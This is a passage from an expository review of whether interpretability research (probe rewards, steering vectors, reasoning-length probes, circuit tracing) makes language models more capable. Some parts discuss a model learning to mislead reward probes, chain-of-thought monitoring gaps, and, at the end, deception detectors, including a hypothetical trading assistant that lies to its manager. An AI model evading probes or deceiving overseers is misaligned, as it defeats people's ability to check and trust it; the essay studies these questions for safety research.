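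Goodfire's main protection is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text produced by the model in training. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing its activations alone. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, and the legibility and relevance ratings are meant to make that harder. The protection seems to have worked, because the corrections improved by Gemini's ratings as well as the probes', and the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations. But the training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

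### Steering during training

Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) uses steering to protect a model from picking up unwanted character traits while it is fine-tuned for something else. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as flattering the user. Fine-tuning can accidentally strengthen such a trait, for example if the training examples contain a lot of flattery.

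*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of why this protection works, describes how to make the vector. A researcher prompts a language model to answer questions with the trait and again with its opposite, and a second model removes answers that don't fit. The researcher then averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the vector to an intermediate layer at every token, then removes it after training.

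Pushing a model towards flattery during training can, oddly, help prevent it. The usual explanation is that the weights then need to change less to fit the training examples. If fitting the examples would move the activations two units in the direction of flattery, and a steering vector already supplies those two units, training changes the weights little in that direction. Removing the vector afterwards also removes the flattery it supplied.

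The alternative is to subtract the vector from the finished model whenever it runs. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the inventors preferred steering during training because it preserved more of the model's capabilities. They did not test whether it weakens the model's refusals of dangerous requests, though other kinds of steering have done so. Steering during training doesn't itself teach the model anything, but it may let developers train on useful data that would otherwise harm the model's character.

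### New abilities or existing ones?

A steering vector is too small to contain much knowledge. In LLaMA-7B, Inference-Time Intervention amounts to adding at most one list of 4,096 numbers per layer, the same for every question. Such a list can't hold the answers to MMLU's questions on 57 subjects, so the extra correct answers must have come from information the model already had. Goodfire's probes give similar evidence. When the team generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim, using the probes to pick one gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than using Gemma's written grades.

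ReFT is less clear-cut, because its edits depend on the input and could in principle compute something new. But Llama-2 7B learned to follow instructions from only 1,000 examples and 18 minutes of training on one chip. A grader then preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 82 percent of the time. The edits took up about a megabyte. Most of what the model needed to write those answers must already have been in the model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering belongs alongside fine-tuning as a way of adapting models, and one advantage it lists is that steering can change behaviour without broadly affecting general capabilities.

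Steering can make a model more useful by bringing out abilities it has but doesn't show, though it can't give the model knowledge it never acquired. Because models can have such hidden abilities, ordinary tests may underestimate what they can do, including things their developers would rather they didn't. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that steering an open model could bring out dangerous abilities, though they think it adds little to the risk from ordinary fine-tuning.

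None of these methods is known to be a standard part of training frontier models, the most capable models available. Prasad and colleagues describe monitoring and steering as the traditional uses of such internal signals and training rewards as a new use, which suggests that using them as rewards was not common practice in early 2026. Frontier companies have little reason to steer models when a prompt does the job with less damage. They have a stronger reason to use probes as rewards, and a company that could grade open-ended work this way for a ninetieth of the usual cost might prefer not to publish the method.

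## Does studying how reasoning models think make them better?

In tests, studying how reasoning models think has made them use less compute, because researchers can often tell from the activations when a model could stop reasoning. The gains in accuracy are smaller, and simpler methods achieve many of them. The research has also clarified what reasoning training teaches, but there is little evidence that it has made such training better or more efficient.

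### Long chains of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, often thousands of tokens of intermediate steps. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as examples of models trained this way. Other developers use distillation, which trains a model on chains of thought from an existing reasoning model.

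Every token in a reasoning chain takes computation and adds to the key-value cache, and much of the chain is redundant. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, studied six open models that wrote an average of 8,281 tokens of thinking per question. They cut each chain at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3 percent of the thinking came after the point where accuracy first peaked.

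Continuing to the end also lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points compared with the best cut. This is probably an overestimate, because each cut was scored on only 16 answers, and the best of many cuts will often owe part of its score to luck.

### Probes for correct answers

A chain of thought often contains several answers to the same problem, because the model reaches an answer, writes "wait" and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether each intermediate answer is correct.

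1. They split each chain into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever they found an expression such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the true one. They merged any chunk without an answer into a neighbour.
3. They saved the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk and trained a small network to turn them into a probability that the answer was correct. For many of the models and datasets, the best version was a plain linear probe.

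The early stopping test used a distilled model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 500 competition problems. The probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 84 percent of the time, and its probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average. The software read the chain in order and stopped at the first answer whose probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24 percent fewer tokens and scored 88.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for complete chains, a difference of about two questions. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19 percent fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping every chain after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe with a similar number of tokens.

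These savings come from one model on one test. Zhang and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test questions themselves, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. The probes also transferred poorly between subjects. One trained on grade-school mathematics ranked answers to logic puzzles correctly only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance, so a developer would probably need labelled reasoning chains for each kind of problem.

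In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report token savings in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Stopping the reasoning when a probe was confident of the answer saved up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, and up to 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with similar accuracy. The study was mainly about whether a written chain of thought reveals what the model has already settled on. On easy questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text. This gap matters for catching dangerous plans by reading chains of thought, so the token savings are a fairly clear case, shown in a controlled test, of safety-relevant research also making models more efficient.

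### How probes compare with other stopping methods

Software can also decide when to stop from the model's output, without looking at its activations. It can interrupt the chain, have the model begin an answer, and check how confident the token probabilities are. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded complete chains from five open models and replayed the same chains to every stopping method. They scored efficiency with a measure that, apart from rounding, is

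$$\frac{a - a_0}{a_H - a_0} \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{C_H}{C}\right),$$

where $a$ is the method's accuracy, $a_0$ the accuracy without thinking, and $C$ the number of tokens used, including any spent on deciding when to stop. The reference values $a_H$ and $C_H$ come from choosing, with hindsight, the smallest thinking budget that gives a correct answer to each question. A method that achieves three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy with twice the reference's tokens scores 0.375.

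The table gives accuracy on mathematics and science, in percent, with the efficiency score in brackets.

| Method | What it reads | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | – | 82.4 | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| No thinking | – | 38.1 | 51.3 | 29.7 |
| DEER | output | 77.3 (0.38) | 74.0 (0.19) | 71.5 (0.33) |
| EntroCut | output | 77.3 (0.38) | 74.1 (0.21) | 70.9 (0.35) |
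| Thought Calibration | activations | 66.1 (0.22) | 51.9 (0.04) | 55.3 (0.16) |
| TERMINATOR | activations | 45.0 (0.09) | 63.3 (0.08) | 28.6 (0.01) |

The methods that read activations did clearly worse than the output-based methods. They did better on coding, where Thought Calibration had the highest score of any method with one model, Gemma 4 E4B. Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain both activation methods, using mathematics problems, so the low scores may reflect a poor replication rather than weak methods. They did not test Zhang's probe. Still, the output-based methods needed no training, which is a large practical advantage.

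Stopping early can also make a correct answer harder for a user to check, which accuracy doesn't measure. In some cases the shortened chain gave weaker support for a correct answer, and some models went on reasoning in the answer after the software had ended the thinking.

### Steering the chain of thought

Researchers can steer the model towards writing a shorter chain instead of stopping the chain. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used keywords to sort the paragraphs of a chain into execution (working through the problem), reflection (checking a step) and transition (trying another approach). Among problems of equal difficulty, chains that ended in wrong answers had more paragraphs of every type, and most of the extra paragraphs were reflection and transition.

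The steering vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two types, computed from 1,000 mathematics problems. Adding the vector at the blank line after each paragraph makes the model more likely to continue its working than to recheck it. The same vector also helped on coding problems.

The main claim is that steering raises accuracy by up to 11 points. With steering, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 67.0 to 78.0 percent on 500 competition problems and used 30 percent fewer tokens. But in that test the model always picked the most probable next token, which can cause a small model to recheck its work endlessly. When the model instead sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it scored 79.9 percent without steering and only 81.6 with it.

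The next table gives the sampled results, averaged over three runs, with token counts in brackets. The word penalty is a simpler method that lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

| Model and task | Unchanged | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 79.9 (4,021) | 80.3 (3,218) | 81.6 (2,976) |
| 7B, mathematics | 89.7 (3,334) | 90.3 (2,831) | 91.3 (2,695) |
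| QwQ-32B, mathematics | 91.1 (3,650) | 92.1 (3,150) | 92.5 (3,160) |
| 1.5B, coding | 29.6 (7,639) | 28.2 (6,755) | 32.2 (6,468) |
| 7B, coding | 49.7 (6,609) | 53.8 (5,895) | 56.3 (5,871) |
| QwQ-32B, coding | 76.2 (5,610) | 81.5 (5,169) | 82.8 (4,959) |

SEAL had the highest accuracy in every row, and its gains on coding are substantial. But the word penalty achieved most of the gain for the largest model, and anyone who can adjust token probabilities can use it. The steering vector seems to add a modest improvement, perhaps because a model that can't write "wait" can still write "let me check that again".

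### What reasoning training adds

If a steering vector can make a model reflect less, another might make an ordinary model reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids, each combining a base model, which had learned only to predict text, with a reasoning model trained from it.

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its chains and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. Its 5 to 15 features correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
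2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.
3. They ran both models together. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid used it. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder picked a kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, the software steered the base model with the matching vector, and the base model wrote the token.

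On 500 competition problems, the hybrid closed 60 percent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1 percent, the hybrid 81.8 and the reasoning model 95.8.

| Reasoning model | Training method | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
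| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 percent for distilled models. In the reinforcement learning group, the software steered only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. When the team replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

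Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it could already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones. Part of their argument is that both kinds of training produce similarly good models. That is true at 32 billion parameters but not at 1.5 billion, where the distilled model scored 93.4 percent and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 58.6 percent. The 32-billion pairs are therefore the fairer comparison, and the difference in steering results is still large there. The researchers acknowledge that their steering vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation teaches.

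Other experiments support the conclusion about reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), researchers kept a base model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only a steering vector for each layer. This matched reinforcement learning on all the weights on standard mathematics tests. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues examined such vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) and found that the last layer's vector acted mainly on the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

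A developer might be able to get the effect of a steering vector without changing the model's activations. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring its reasoning up to the level of the version trained by reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a base model recovered much of a reasoning model's performance when the reasoning model made a few decisions for it, mostly about planning.

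### Has this made training cheaper?

The hybrid doesn't save any computation, since the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model. It also requires a reasoning model that has already been trained. Venhoff's experiment explains what that training added but does not replace the training.

Training only the steering vectors comes closer to saving resources in practice, because it needs far less memory than updating billions of weights. Sinii and colleagues found that the vectors also work in other models of the same family, so a developer might be able to train them once and reuse them. But steering vectors alone don't reduce the computing needed for the model to write many long attempts for the software to grade. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of training settings and tasks.

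*Resa* (2025) describes a way to tune reasoning models through sparse autoencoders, at an estimated training cost of about one dollar per model. That estimate excludes the cost of the distillation that had already taught models such as R1-Distill to reason, so it is not comparable with the cost of making a reasoning model from a base model.

The clearest lesson for training may be that, if reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a developer whose small model lacks some kind of reasoning step should use distillation, training it on examples from a stronger model. But developers were already distilling models before Venhoff's paper, so the finding explains an existing practice.

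### From "Thought Anchors" to training signals

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies which sentences in a chain of thought matter most. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one of its measures, which scores a sentence by how strongly certain attention heads attend to it from sentences several steps later. In many high-scoring sentences, the model plans its next steps or questions earlier ones without adding facts or calculations.

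*Hiding in Plain Sight* applies the idea to keep others from gaining capabilities. If a company's model shows its chain of thought, a rival may train on it. Altering the anchor sentences could make the chain less useful for such training while leaving most of its content and the final answer intact.

The closest known attempt to build a training method on similar findings is *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025), which cites "Thought Anchors". Reinforcement learning often gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, whether the token set the approach or only completed a word. This method uses attention patterns to give more credit to tokens where the model looks far back in the text and to "anchor" tokens that later steps depend on. The paper reports consistent gains on reasoning tasks. Giving extra credit to random tokens instead would test whether the attention patterns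 cause those gains. The citation alone doesn't show that "Thought Anchors" contributed to the method.

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) goes further and grades the model's internal computation. Its reward model, which is tiny by current standards at about 46 million parameters, takes activations and attention patterns as input instead of the written steps. The rationale is that different internal processes can produce text that a grader can't tell apart, so a text-only grader rewards them equally. For a single fixed model, however, identical text produces identical activations, so any advantage must come from details that a text grader misses or from changes in the model during training.

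Such rewards need careful controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) cites a finding that some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious, so a higher score after training on an internal signal might have little to do with what the signal measures. *P2S* (2026) describes rewards that come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to the correct answer. An activation-based reward would have to beat these as well. It also carries the risk that training changes the activations just to raise the grader's score, which Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid by using a frozen copy of the model.

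### Length penalties and token budgets

A developer can shorten chains of thought without this research by subtracting a little from the training reward for each token the model writes. The model learns to write less as long as shorter chains still lead to correct answers, and the finished model needs no extra software. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) lists Kimi's developers among those who have used length rewards or penalties in training. Asking for brevity in the prompt is even simpler, but the results depend heavily on the wording.

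Another option is to limit the number of thinking tokens. Guan and colleagues calculated how well an ideal version of each strategy could do if it knew the results in advance. Choosing the best limit for each question would match the accuracy of full chains with 35.0 percent of the tokens. Choosing the best stopping point for each chain would need only 14.2 percent, because two chains from the same model on the same question can become redundant at very different points. A good probe could therefore beat any token limit. But the practical methods they tested, one for each strategy, all fell short of the ideal, and the one for stopping individual chains read token probabilities, not activations.

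Another simple alternative is to ask the model whether it has thought enough, as in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a version of this approach scored 70.4 percent with gpt-oss-20b, better than the methods that read activations but worse than DEER.

Neither Guan's benchmark nor Nguyen's compares a probe with a length penalty, so it isn't clear whether a probe would save much in a model that had already learned to be brief. Probes also take more work to deploy. *NEAT* (2026) presents a method that watches individual neurons to decide when to stop. It tests the method only on models of up to 14 billion parameters and warns that adding it to highly optimised inference software may take further engineering. It is unclear whether any laboratory uses probes or steering vectors to shorten its models' reasoning.

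## Does finding the cause of a model's mistakes help to fix them?

Finding the cause of a mistake has led to a fix in some small models trained on artificial tasks. In larger models, researchers have mostly corrected individual answers while the model runs, and commercial developers seem to repair their models in other ways.

Ideally, researchers notice that a model keeps making a certain mistake, find the part of the computation that causes it, and eliminate the mistake by changing that part or the training that produced it. They then check that the fix works on new cases and hasn't damaged anything else. Researchers have completed most of these steps for long multiplication, but they have usually stopped earlier with other mistakes.

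### Long multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer model trained only on questions and answers got about 1 percent of new problems right. Another model of the same size succeeded with a method from earlier research. Its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, and the software removed a little more of these on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The team could then look for what the successful model had learned that the other had not.

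In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a running sum, which adds the products that belong in that place to the carry from the place before:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10.$$

Here $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the last digits of the two numbers, and $c_0$ is the last digit of the answer. For 47 × 36, the first running sum is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 4. The next is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, which gives 9 and another carry of 4. The third is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so the answer is 1692. In a four-digit problem, the answer's fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four that are added at that position and six that affect it through the carry.

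In the successful model, each first-layer attention head attended to one digit from each number and stored information about their product at the current token. Second-layer heads then collected the stored products needed for each digit of the answer. A probe could read the running sum from this model's activations much more accurately than from the failing model's. The failing model learned the answer's first digit and last two digits early and the third-to-last digit later, but it never learned the four in between.

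The team's fix turns the probe into a teacher. They attached a probe to each of two heads in the second layer and trained the probes and the network together, with an extra penalty when a probe's reading $z$ differed from the running sum:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2 .$$

| Model | Training | Problems solved |
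|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | questions and answers | about 1% |
| 12 layers | questions and answers | about 1% |
| 2 layers | working, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | questions and answers, plus the running-sum penalty | 99% |

The 99 percent accuracy was measured on new problems of the same size, so it doesn't show that the fix helps with longer numbers. Bai and colleagues describe the fix as specific to this task and hope others will find a general one. For each new task, a developer would have to know the right intermediate values and write a program to supply them. She could usually let the model call that program instead of applying the fix. Bai and colleagues note that commercial models that multiply correctly may already use tools.

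The analysis also contributed less to the fix than the order of the work suggests. Anyone who knows long multiplication could have proposed the running sum as a training target. The probes showed that the failing model lacked this sum, which made the proposal worth trying.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that multiplication looks difficult only because a transformer receives the digits in a single line. If the products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. On this view, researchers who began with the transformer and asked what it was missing overlooked a simpler solution.

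### Numbers as clock hands

Bai's successful model stored the ten digits as the corners of two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. Larger language models also represent numbers in repeating patterns. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes such patterns in three models. The most accurate of them, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 98 percent of all additions of two numbers below 100.

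A periodic feature works like a clock hand. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, the model stores

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

which is the hand's position on a dial with $T$ marks. To add 59 to 36, a network can turn both hands by 59. On the dial with 10 marks, the hand moves from 6 to 5, which is the last digit of the sum. On the dial with 100 marks, it moves from 36 to 95.

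Experiments show that these patterns matter for accuracy. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), models trained from scratch added less accurately than models first trained on ordinary text. Giving them only the missing part, the pre-trained models' number embeddings (the lists of values that represent each number at the input), fixed the problem.

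FoNE, which some of the same researchers designed, builds the pattern in. Ordinary models split a long number into several tokens, but FoNE uses one token for the whole number. The software computes sines and cosines of the number, with periods that are powers of ten, and adds them to a learned "number" token. When the model outputs a number, the software reads each digit from the sine and cosine with the matching period.

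The evidence for FoNE so far comes only from controlled tests. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), work in 2025 showed that building periodic features into models improves how they learn arithmetic. No widely used model is known to have adopted FoNE, and a developer would have to change how the model reads and writes numbers to use it. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) says this kind of encoding makes addition simple, but judges FoNE unsuitable under the paper's own requirements, for instance because the rotation used to add numbers cannot multiply them.

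*Convergent Evolution* also gives a reason to be careful with the original diagnosis. Transformers and two other kinds of network had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in their number embeddings, but so did a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often. A network with a strong pattern may still be unable to tell numbers' last digits apart, because the embeddings for different digits can overlap. A researcher who relied on the pattern alone could therefore credit a model with a mechanism it lacks.

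### Questions that take two steps

A model may correctly name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his wife, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collected questions of this kind that six open models got wrong although they answered each half correctly. It excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as naming Yoko Ono whenever "Imagine" appears.

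To see when the model had worked out each name, they used PatchScope, which the Engram paper used to describe Diana layer by layer. The first name usually appeared in the early layers, at the last word of "the performer of Imagine". The second appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the first name appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Llama 2 13B had no such delay, with averages of 7.7 and 7.4.

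Biran and colleagues proposed that the model identifies Lennon too late. If the fact about his wife is stored in the early layers, a model that identifies him at layer 12 has already passed them. To test this, they ran the question once, saved the activations from a later layer, and ran it again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer. This gave the early layers information that normally arrives too late for them to use.

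| Model | Failed questions tested | Corrected by re-inserting at the end of the first step | Corrected by re-inserting at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |

These rates overstate what a user could gain. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Some successes will be luck, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which pair to use. They say that re-insertion is not yet practical and that chain-of-thought prompting would be far more effective. That fits their explanation, because once the model has written "John Lennon", it can use the name from the first layer onward when it predicts the next token.

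A later paper, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), reports that at the last token of a question, the final answer is often easier to read from the activations than the intermediate name, even in early layers. This complicates the account, because models may not always work through such questions one step at a time.

No developer is known to have trained a released model based on Biran's finding, but researchers have trained models that use the same remedy. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so a fact stored in an early layer is available again on the next pass. Looping is older than Biran's paper, and the later work could have happened without that paper. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tests whether looping lets a model learn three-step questions from fewer examples. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a model that looped twice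 learned to combine facts in new ways, but its accuracy remained far from perfect.

The remedy also depends on how the model is trained. Most of these studies train a network to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) trained a looped transformer, an ordinary one and DiscoLoop's design to predict every token. All three answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate name had never appeared in a two-step example. Zhang and Chen then built a version that passes the intermediate name to the second loop as if it were a new input token. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained only on answers. When trained to predict every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

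In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found in tests that requiring a correct answer after every loop made nearly all of a stored fact readable after the first loop. They also intervened on a released looped model and found that the intermediate names affect its answers. The diagnosis has thus held up fairly well, but no one has yet turned it into a training method that works for an ordinary language model.

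### Repairing one answer at a time

Several chatbots have said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing prompts that ask the same question in different formats, such as with and without a "Q:" in front. It treats the mistake as a result of the format and corrects it by changing what certain attention heads contribute. If the wording determines whether the model answers correctly, though, a user can fix the mistake more easily by rewording the prompt.

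A reader of *Introducing Transluce*, a forum post about a new organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI models, reported a similar repair. A Llama model had answered that "berry" contains no r. The reader used the organisation's interface and found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two. This is one person's account of one question, and it doesn't show whether the model could still answer questions about Indian prices with the neurons off.

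Other mistakes can't be corrected by switching off one small part of a model. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines wrong signs in calculations such as determinants. In one test on 192 errors from a Llama model, switching off any one of 12 candidate attention heads corrected none of the errors. The most influential head had less than 7 percent of the effect of the feed-forward layers combined. A researcher can therefore know roughly where in a network a mistake arises and still have no small part to change that would fix it.

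### Tracing answers inside Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) is the most detailed study of a commercial model's mechanisms. The researchers trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows which features influence which others on the way to the answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they checked the important links by changing the same features in the real model.

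"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are successes, and even they capture only a small part of what the model does. When the method works, a trained researcher usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer.

One of the examples explains a kind of hallucination. In conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and lead it to decline. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name was unfamiliar. When asked the same about the basketball player Michael Jordan, it replied "Basketball", because his name suppressed the "can't answer" features. The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name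 but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write.

Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model's features. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin, and weakening them in the Karpathy question eventually made it decline to answer. They often had to change features far beyond their normal range, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

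The obvious remedy is to train the model on questions about famous people that it can't answer, so that a familiar name alone no longer switches off the refusal. But the experiments adjust features on individual prompts and do not produce a repaired model. Goodfire reduced made-up claims by training with probes as rewards, but its method did not require knowing this circuit.

The study's arithmetic example shows why fixing a mechanism may have side effects. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5. One feature involved responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal article from its volume number. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. An engineer who edited this feature to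 correct a sum could therefore also change citations.

The example also shows that a developer can't rely on asking the model for the cause of a mistake. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, which was not the method it had used.

### Tracing mistakes to the training data

A developer may not need to know which components produce a mistake if she can find the training examples that caused it. A crude way to look for them is to compare gradients. Suppose $g_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the correct answer to a question that the model gets wrong, and $g_z$ is the gradient on some training example. One training step on that example, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the question by about

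$$-\eta\, g_f \cdot g_z .$$

Suppose a toy model has two weights and $g_f$ is (2, −1). An example with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 2 with $g_f$, so training on it makes the right answer more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −3, so training on it makes the right answer less likely. The developer could remove examples like the second or add more like the first. More careful methods also account for the shape of the loss around the current weights, which takes a lot of computation for large models and huge collections of text.

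These scores rank examples by their effect on the answer but don't explain the mechanism, so, like the gradient noise scale, they barely count as interpretability. Scoring examples and studying mechanisms can still support each other. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) analyses how a very small model combines facts, and uses the analysis to improve the training data. It adds examples that map a name to itself, such as "John Lennon" to "John Lennon", which help the model link two facts about the same person. A change like this would be easy to try at scale, because it affects only the training text.

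### How developers usually repair mistakes

Most of the mistakes above have ordinary fixes. A model can use a calculator for multiplication, write down the intermediate name in a two-step question, and search the web for a paper's authors. For mistakes that depend on wording, a developer can add correct answers in many formats to the training data. These fixes skip the two steps that take the most work, finding the mechanism and designing a change to it, but developers still have to test them on new cases.

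The best-known repair of a commercial model seems not to have relied on interpretability. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but withdrew it because it flattered users too much. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts describes how people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by "free-form analysis", and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or set of activations. Potts says that if interpretability had played a meaningful part in the repair, he would have been convinced of its value for safety.

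The GPT-4o repair would be a success for interpretability under the broad definition that Potts uses elsewhere in the essay, but under the narrower one used here it counts only if OpenAI's engineers looked at the model's internal computation. Outsiders can't tell whether they did.

Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would also invest in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them. An engineer who has trained away a mistake on every prompt she thought of can't be sure the model won't make it on others, and knowing the cause would tell her where else to look.

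## Is research on detecting deception and hidden goals low in spillover?

Research on detecting deception and hidden goals has so far added little to AI capabilities. In the clearest documented case of spillover, a general-purpose tool that Anthropic used in a safety audit also led its researchers to a fault in a commercial model's training data. Other spillover is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

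### Judging an answer and judging a model

A deception detector reads a model's activations as the model writes a single answer and estimates how likely that answer is to be a lie. It could be used, for example, when a model working as a trading assistant buys shares on an inside tip and tells its manager that it relied on public news.

An auditor judges a whole model without knowing what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. She might need to find that it favours one country's interests whenever a user asks about foreign policy, although it denies this when asked.

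In both tasks, the model's own words are weak evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares relying on them to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be of some use, but nobody would depend on them. This is the main reason to look at activations as well.

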